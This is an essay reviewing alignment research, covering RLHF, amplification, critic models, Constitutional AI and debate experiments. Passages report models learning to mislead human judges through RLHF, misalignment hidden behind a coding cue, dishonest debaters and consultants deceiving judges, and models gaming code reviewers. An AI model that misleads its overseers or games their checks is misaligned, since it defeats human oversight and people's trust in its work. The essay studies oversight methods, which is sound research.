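These estimates in weeks are for the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not the effect of RLHF alone. If RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's impact, Habryka's figure falls to between 4 and 8 weeks, and it falls further if another company would soon have built RLHF. If Christiano is right that a chatbot trained on good conversations would have done about as well, RLHF's share is only days.

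Weeks may also be the wrong measure. Habryka worried more about how many companies had joined the race, since he considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the leading AI labs and expected their rivalry to make regulation harder. But ChatGPT also alerted governments and the public. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the issue later in 2023, in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano guessed, without being sure, that the attention ChatGPT attracted was a net negative. He thought that without ChatGPT, the same wake-up call might have come with GPT-4 or a later model, leaving less time to prepare.

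Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, objects more broadly that the fundamental danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than the AI escaping control. On this view, much alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophe even when it succeeds. Christiano had conceded part of this to Patel, agreeing that alignment makes AI more useful to everyone, including authoritarian governments, and that someone worried enough about such uses could reasonably oppose it. But he thought that leaving AI unreliable was one of the most damaging ways to gain time, and he cared enough about the risk of AI systems taking over to consider alignment research worth doing despite this drawback. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely should find Nielsen's argument much stronger.

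### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

For evidence, Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* worked out from OpenAI's documentation that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. One commenter who used the models most days noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, but a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

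These are impressions, and the comparison has two flaws. OpenAI may have used different data for the two models. More importantly, the answers 002 learned to imitate included model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Both models therefore learned from human preferences, so the comparison shows at most what reinforcement learning added, not how good a model would have been without any human ratings.

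Habryka thought Microsoft's February 2023 launch of a chatbot in its Bing search engine was a better test. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern inferred that Microsoft had used supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. This is the best evidence on his side, because companies care about a chatbot's worst answers as well as its average ones. Another commenter similarly guessed that RLHF helps only modestly in producing good answers but more in avoiding bad ones.

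As an experiment, though, Sydney is badly confounded. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a different model from ChatGPT's, and it could read web pages, including some that users had written to influence it. It also repeated itself a lot. One commenter pointed out that neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's chatbot LaMDA did so, although neither had RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had done the supervised training poorly. The rush to compete with ChatGPT may not explain this. Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India complained of hostile replies from Sydney a week before ChatGPT came out, though it could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with supervised training alone, it would still fail far worse than ChatGPT. But Microsoft was using RLHF in Bing by March 2023, so the bet's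 condition was probably never met.

The most informative later testimony comes from John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT. When Patel asked whether outsiders could have made it by fine-tuning an OpenAI model, Schulman thought that one round of training on human-written conversations would not have been enough. Several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have come "pretty close", but would have taken real work and looked a bit more like reinforcement learning. The chat format also helped because labelers had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, whereas completing a text helpfully is confusing for both people and models. Schulman's account mostly supports Christiano, but it suggests that he made the substitute sound easier than it was.

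Habryka wanted examples of teams that had RLHF but no connection to OpenAI's alignment researchers. Anthropic and DeepMind did not qualify, since both employed former OpenAI researchers. Christiano pointed to Schulman, who specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety. Direct preference optimization builds on RLHF, so it does not show that there was an independent route either.

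Habryka is therefore probably right that the alignment program brought full-scale RLHF forward. But a usable substitute existed, so chatbots, let alone AGI, did not necessarily arrive sooner by the same amount. Christiano's lower estimates for RLHF itself look more plausible, although the evidence does not rule out an effect of several weeks.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

Critics also argue that RLHF hides a model's faults without fixing them. Training on human approval discourages behavior that looks bad, but not harmful behavior that looks fine. They fear that researchers will then have fewer visible failures to study and that developers will feel too secure to look for deeper solutions.

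Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also deliberately train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results, which makes realistic failures easier to produce and study. He thought that developers without RLHF would have tried many other superficial fixes before turning to it, rather than finding deeper solutions.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes close to the experiment he had in mind. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on question answering and programming, measuring both human approval and correctness. RLHF raised approval but not necessarily correctness, and people made more mistakes when judging the outputs. On question answering, they more often marked wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. Training on a better reward improved correctness, and the model misled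 people far less often. Critics are therefore right that RLHF can make errors harder to see, but the flawed reward caused this, and the researchers could detect the problem because they could check the answers.

Imitating good answers can hide problems as well. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, training that also makes a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Malicious answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for an answer formatted as Python code, which resembled the flawed training data, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that cue. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

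That is a small remainder, but mixing good and bad data from the start concealed much more misalignment. After fine-tuning on 20% flawed code and 80% good conversation, the model gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when the prompt contained the coding cue and less than 0.4% of the time when it did not. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they support Christiano's view that the alternatives to RLHF can also cover up problems. However, Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 in a model that had gone through RLHF.

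These results also expose a weakness in Christiano's answer. Unlike researchers who plant a flaw, a company that has accidentally trained on bad examples doesn't know which cue to test for, so its model may pass every ordinary test.

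## Using AI to help people judge AI: task decomposition, critiques and AI feedback

RLHF works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano saw it partly as preparation for iterated amplification, a method for training models on questions that no person can answer or judge alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. People's judgments may be far from the best possible, and seeing how each design turns out would take about ten years.

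Amplification itself is still confined to research, but AI companies now widely use the broader idea behind it, that AI systems can help judge other AI systems.

### How iterated amplification works

A person receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question. The developers then train the model to give that final answer directly, without the splitting. The improved model is a better helper, so the person can now handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If $X_n$ is the model after $n$ cycles and $H$ is the person, then

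$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

where $\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$ means the person working with several copies of the model. To save time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and takes over most of that work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the helpers also inspect the model as it changes during training.

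One task in the 2018 experiments is like moving through a building in which a sign in each room names the next room to enter. Suppose room 1 leads to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1, and the task is to find where someone who starts in room 1 will be after eight moves. In the first cycle, the model can't help yet, but the person can answer two-move questions by reading two signs, and the model learns to answer them too. In the second cycle, the person asks the model where two moves from room 1 lead (room 5) and where two moves from room 5 lead (room 4). From this, the model learns to answer four-move questions. In the third cycle, the model answers that four moves from room 1 lead to room 4 and that four moves from room 4 lead to room 2, so the person will be in room 2 after eight moves. Each cycle doubles the number of moves, although the person never asks more than two questions.

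Errors can compound in the same way. Suppose the model gets 95% of two-move questions right and imitates its targets perfectly from then on. A four-move answer needs two correct two-move answers, so accuracy falls to 90%. It falls to 81% for eight moves, 66% for 16 and 44% for 32. If the model starts at 99.9%, it still gets 98% of the 32-move questions right, so each level has to be almost perfect before the next builds on it. In practice, the model also imitates its targets imperfectly, which further reduces accuracy in every cycle.

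Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five such puzzles. A model trained this way learned them almost as quickly as one given ordinary training on correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split up real problems. The training loop closely resembles that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The main difference is that amplification has no game rules to determine who has won, so only the person's way of combining answers defines a good result.

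### Summaries of whole books

According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano hoped to have a prototype of amplification with language models around the end of 2018. The first large test of splitting up a task came almost three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize books. The books, mostly novels, averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. At each level, labelers compared summaries by reading only the text the model had received. Reading the whole book for each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much.

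For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than those the labelers had written, and many read like lists of events. Scores were lower for whole books than for any single step, as one would expect if errors build up. Extra training on the higher levels did not help, and the last model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before. Splitting the books also removed context. The model mistook a request for the heroine's hand in a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal because it had seen only that passage.

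Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and Christiano helped to manage the team. The method therefore clearly came from the alignment program, but the program did not invent task decomposition. Wu and colleagues trace it to reinforcement learning research from the early 1990s, and other groups were already summarizing long documents in stages.

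The project also helped answer whether comparisons are more useful than good demonstrations, which the earlier work on Reddit summaries had left open. On single passages, 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better, and each comparison took labelers a third as long as a demonstration.

### Critics for text and code

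A simpler way to help a judge is to point out what is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, cite amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as earlier proposals for this kind of help. They trained models at OpenAI to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Labelers found about 50% more flaws when they were given eight model-written critiques than when they worked alone.

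Some of those extra flaws might have been spurious, so the team also had people write misleading summaries, each with a planted flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summaries' writers accepted about the same share of critiques as valid, 71% with help and 73% without. The study also found that models could recognize some bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them, a mild version of the problem that ELK addresses. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

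OpenAI later tried critics on data from ChatGPT's training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Planting the bugs made the rankings more reliable, because the contractors knew what a good critique should find.

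CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally. CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a labeler had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it pointed out a problem, people agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second labeler gave a "flawless" answer a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had found a problem.

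The critic model's main fault was that it invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. Testing whether a model trained with these critiques would write better code was too expensive, so they assumed it would.

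### Constitutional AI and AI feedback

Critics leave the final judgment to a person. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the person for part of the training. Their team at Anthropic wanted a harmless assistant without collecting any human labels about harm, and wrote 16 principles for a model to apply. One asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The procedure has two stages, the first covering steps 1 to 3:

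1. Give a model trained only to be helpful a prompt that invites a harmful answer, such as a request to hack into a neighbor's wifi.
2. Pick a principle at random, have the model criticize its answer by that principle, and have it write a revision. Do this four times in a row.
3. Fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.
4. Have the resulting model write two answers to each prompt.
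5. Show both answers and a random principle to another language model, and ask which answer is better. Record the probability $q$ that it gives to answer A.
6. Train a reward model on these AI judgments about harm and on human judgments about helpfulness.
7. Run reinforcement learning against the reward model, as in RLHF.

Steps 4 to 7 are reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The loss in step 6 is a small change to the one in RLHF:

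$$\text{loss} = -q \log P(A \text{ preferred}) - (1-q) \log P(B \text{ preferred})$$

If the judging model gives answer A a probability of 70%, the reward model learns to predict 70%, whereas a person's choice would count as 100%. When the judging model reasoned aloud first, it became far too certain, so the team limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They used 182,831 comparisons made by AI about harm and 135,296 made by people about helpfulness.

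Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained with RLHF, and it almost never gave evasive answers. Part of this advantage may have arisen because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal, while the earlier human labels used to train the RLHF models probably rewarded evasion. Self-criticism also mattered less than the design suggests. The critiques were often inaccurate, and for large models, asking for a revision directly worked almost as well. Too much training made the model harsh or led it to add stock reassurances.

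Constitutional AI clearly came out of alignment research, but it is only loosely connected to the amplification program. Bai and colleagues present their method mainly as an extension of RLHF. They cite amplification as one of several proposals for scaling up supervision, and thank Christiano for discussions. The most closely related work they name is research on self-critique, including that of Saunders and colleagues, and Sparrow, DeepMind's 2022 chat model, whose training also broke harmlessness down into separate rules. Constitutional AI does not split up questions, and the judge need not be any better informed than the model it judges. The first stage does resemble amplification in one way, since the model learns to produce immediately what it had previously reached only after several rounds of revision.

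AI feedback soon proved useful beyond questions of harm. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that it worked about as well as human feedback for summarization and for helpful and harmless dialogue. It improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the AI judge was the same size as the model being trained. A variant in which a language model scored the answers directly, without a separate reward model, worked even better. Christiano recalls that his circle had discussed using a model's own predictions of human judgments instead of collecting new ones. Since AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, others would probably have tried them soon after models became good enough.

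*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as less noisy but more biased. This understates human bias, since labelers can share biases too. But a single AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so collecting more of its judgments will not average them out.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

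Ought, a research organization that had studied whether real questions can be split up, proposed another way to supervise work that is hard to judge as a whole, by approving the process a system uses to reach its result (Ought, 2022). For example, instead of training an AI business adviser to maximize later returns, developers would train it to recommend decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools. The system would then have less opportunity to game a measure of results, and developers could train it on tasks whose results take years to arrive.

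OpenAI tested a narrower version in mathematics, where feedback on final answers can reward bad reasoning. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes still gets the correct answer, 1/4. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people mark individual steps in a model's solutions and trained a reward model on the marks. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), they collected 800,000 marks, and the resulting system solved 78% of test problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over feedback on final answers at about 8%.

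Step-by-step supervision had another source. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues, had already compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step. Final-answer feedback was enough to get answers right and needed fewer labels, but step-by-step feedback helped when the reasoning itself had to be sound. Lightman and colleagues thank Uesato for discussions, so the two projects were in contact. Lightman's team released its data, known as PRM800K, in the hope of encouraging alignment research. This is good evidence that alignment motivated the work, but not that the work came from amplification.

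Having people mark every step proved too expensive at a large scale. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to complete a solution many times from a given step and count how often the result is correct. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. This costs less than human marking, but it depends on knowing the final answer, which Ought wanted to avoid.

Researchers still use the human data. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) trained a reward model on part of PRM800K. But *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps is as opaque and as easy to game as a learned judge of answers, and proposes checking steps with programs where possible. Human step-by-step supervision has clearly reached the research level of adoption, but there is little public evidence that companies rely on it.

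### AI judges and code reviewers in 2026

AI judges have spread much further. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes how they began as a cheap source of preference labels, then became a standard way to evaluate models, and more recently scored answers against rubrics during training. A rubric is a written list of criteria. For a medical question, it might give five points for advising urgent care and three for mentioning a drug interaction, and subtract four for an invented source. Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible on tasks that no program can check. But a 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort what the model learns.

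Anthropic still trains its models toward a written constitution, so at least that part of Constitutional AI has reached the highest level of adoption. It is less clear whether the company still uses the 2022 procedure.

Automated critics have also become a product. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes a reviewer that comments on proposed code changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, presents the reviewer as a response to AI systems writing more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) calls the work scalable oversight in practice.

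The reviewer came out of oversight research, as its authors' earlier work confirms. Maja Trębacz was a main author on the CriticGPT paper and had earlier worked on Sparrow with McAleese and with Irving, one of the inventors of debate. Sam Arnesen had published experiments on debate. The reviewer therefore passes the stated-aim and transmission tests. The counterfactual case is weaker, because other researchers had used neural networks to review code since at least 2018 and commercial demand was obvious. Oversight research probably affected how and when OpenAI built its reviewer more than whether such tools would exist.

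By late 2025, the reviewer checked every proposed change to OpenAI's own code, and over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. A summary by the software company ZenML, *deploying agentic code review at scale with gpt 5 codex*, reports that the reviewer also checked more than 100,000 outside changes a day, and that OpenAI's developers edited their code after 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer worked much better when it could read the whole codebase rather than only the changed lines, whereas CriticGPT had seen only short pieces of code. Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blogs, describes how OpenAI's teams write their own rules for the reviewer.

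These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. The same Codex model writes and reviews code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Trębacz warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much and that models could learn to game it.

### The part of amplification that did not transfer

Amplification was meant to make models far more capable than the person supervising them by repeating the cycle of splitting tasks and training many times. No AI company has disclosed that it trains models this way. The book project split the task by a fixed method and never trained a single model to go directly from a book to its summary. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as "only the first step of recursive reward modeling" and say they do not know when a second step would be appropriate.

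Researchers have since given more attention to debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) lists amplification among the proposals, but the five sets of earlier experiments it discusses all tested debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls debate the leading method. Splitting up long texts is also less useful now that models can read a whole book at once, though a person judging the summary may still not have read the book.

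The models of the time were also too weak. Task decomposition, like debate, needed models about 100 times larger than Christiano had expected. By the time much larger models were available, a single critique or an AI judge with a rubric already met many of the companies' immediate needs, so they had less reason to try the full method.

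## Debate: the proposal and the experiments on whether it helps a judge

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to better understand amplification. In debate, an opponent attacks the weakest part of an answer, so the person only has to judge the result and doesn't have to split up the question. Since 2022, several groups have tested whether debate helps a judge find the right answer. It has usually helped when the debaters could quote evidence the judge couldn't otherwise see. Results have been mixed when the judge already had all the information.

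### How the game works

Two copies of an AI system receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. That copy wins and the other loses. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. The debates train the system, which can afterward answer questions without debating.

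Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can check Bob's reply without comparing everything else about the two places. Alice can't switch to Hawaii now, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The debate follows one line of argument out of an enormous number. If both sides make their strongest arguments, that line is evidence about all the others, much as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

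The same narrowing works for counting. Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. Alice must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then picks the half to dispute.

| Numbers in dispute | Alice's count for each half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
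| 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 15 is 3 times 5. Thirty splits are enough for the numbers up to a billion. If Alice had truthfully said six, she could also have given true counts at every later step, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

### What perfect play could achieve

To find out how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, $H$. The program runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system supplies an answer and $H$ checks it, $H$ can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. With two debaters, Alice tries to make $H$ output 1 and Bob tries to make it output 0. Alice can force a win exactly when

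$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\, H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), Alice has a further statement ($x_2$), and so on, until $H$ accepts Alice's answer to the question $q$. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

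The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can take unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that somebody has chosen the right judging program for the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, but they take it as a sign that a weak judge need not limit how hard the questions can be. They also found that although a debate can check a long simulation step by step, if each step involves chance, Alice can pick outcomes that are plausible one at a time but extremely unlikely together.

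"AI safety via debate" reports one formal experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from six random pixels of ink, which it did 59.4% of the time. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image and claimed different digits. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not misreport, until the judge had six. The judge picked whichever claimed digit fit the pixels better. An image counted as a success only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies about it, which happened for 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% on random pixels and 85.2% with debate.

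The honest side's success depended heavily on making the liar commit to one false digit at the start. When the liar could adapt the lie to the pixels already shown, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Debaters could also reveal only inked pixels, so lies such as calling a 5 an 8 often worked, because the honest debater could not show the blank space that disproved them. The debaters chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so the experiment comes closer to perfect play than debates in language can.

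### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The theorem assumes that debaters can compute anything, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's claim is false, but a real debater may not. Suppose Bob has good reason to think Alice has miscounted the primes in some huge range, but he cannot count the primes in either half. When Alice splits her total, Bob has to guess which half contains the error. If the error is always in just one half, he has a 50% chance of guessing right each time and about a one in a million chance of following the error through 20 splits. If he guesses wrong at any split, he ends up disputing a true statement and loses.

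In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains an error somewhere, and the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step. The dishonest debater does not need to know where the error is either. Telling judges to distrust long arguments would not solve the problem, because a long, correct argument can look the same to them. This undermines debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since building such an argument may take far less work than finding its flaw. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a variant called prover-estimator debate to reduce the dishonest debater's advantage.

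Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and that a human judge may lose track of a long debate even if each step is easy to check.

### Questions about a story the judge has not read

Researchers had no debaters more intelligent than the judge for these experiments, so they used debaters who knew more. The early studies took questions from QuALITY, a reading test based mostly on science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Someone who hasn't read the story can only guess between them, but reading it is usually enough to answer correctly.

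The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story, too little time to read it properly. Some workers also saw selected quotes, and others saw the quotes plus a written argument for each answer. On the roughly half of the questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, quotes raised accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement, with accuracy at 71.7%.

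Those arguments included no rebuttals, so it remained unclear whether rebuttals would help. The group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a counterargument to each side and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Under the simpler of two scoring rules, the judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counterarguments, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

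Michael, Mahdi and colleagues made two changes in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges saw only the short quotes from the story that the debaters chose to reveal, which software marked as genuine. The judges could also ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Most of the debaters were students on New York University's debate team.

The study also introduced consultancy, now the usual comparison for debate. A single expert argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random, so half the time the expert argues for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model learns to convince someone who cannot check its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of AI has the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

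Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which should happen more often as consultants become more skilled. In about half of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and more skilled debaters should do this less. But the team added consultancy several months into the study, so the two conditions did not have exactly the same participants. They also concede that their debaters may have missed strong ways to mislead a judge.

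When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 revealed less than half as much of the story per round as people did and often repeated quotes. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, and judges did better in those cases than when it argued for the right answer.

A few months later, AI debaters were good enough to help a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to argue about the same kind of stories, again hidden from the judge. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. An AI judge that could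 read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive consultants made the AI judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because the side with the correct answer gained more from the extra skill. This is the best experimental support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the setting favors honesty. As with the MNIST pixels, a debater could choose misleading quotes but could not pass off an invented one as genuine.

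### When the judge has the same information

Quotes from a hidden story help the judge find evidence, but overseeing a more capable system may instead mean checking a proof or program that is in full view. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. Debate was better than consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer. A harder test is whether debate is better than letting the judge answer alone. It was when the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when there was no hidden text.

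*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps the judge in some experiments and not in others. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition has no critic, but the proposer still defends its own solution, so no model has to argue for an answer it judged incorrect.

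The experiments measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. One of the gains shrank from 14 points to 7 with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

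In the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was alone. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. The judges in the successful pairs also checked the critic's objections by working through the problem. In one of the failed pairs, the judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarized what the two sides had said. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the judge's checking.

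Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues suggest using a single independent critique when the goal is only to label an answer, because it costs less. This is closer to CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer than to the long exchanges that Irving and colleagues described, so the most useful part of debate may be one that AI companies already use.

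### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on judges who, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, already had opinions about the subject. They recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and the benefit was larger for people with mainstream views. When people in this group remained wrong, consultancy raised their confidence more than debate did.

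*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics on which people have weaker opinions. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. People chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

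The study analyzed judgments from 507 people in five experiments, but its main result comes from the 92 who answered the same question before and after judging a debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

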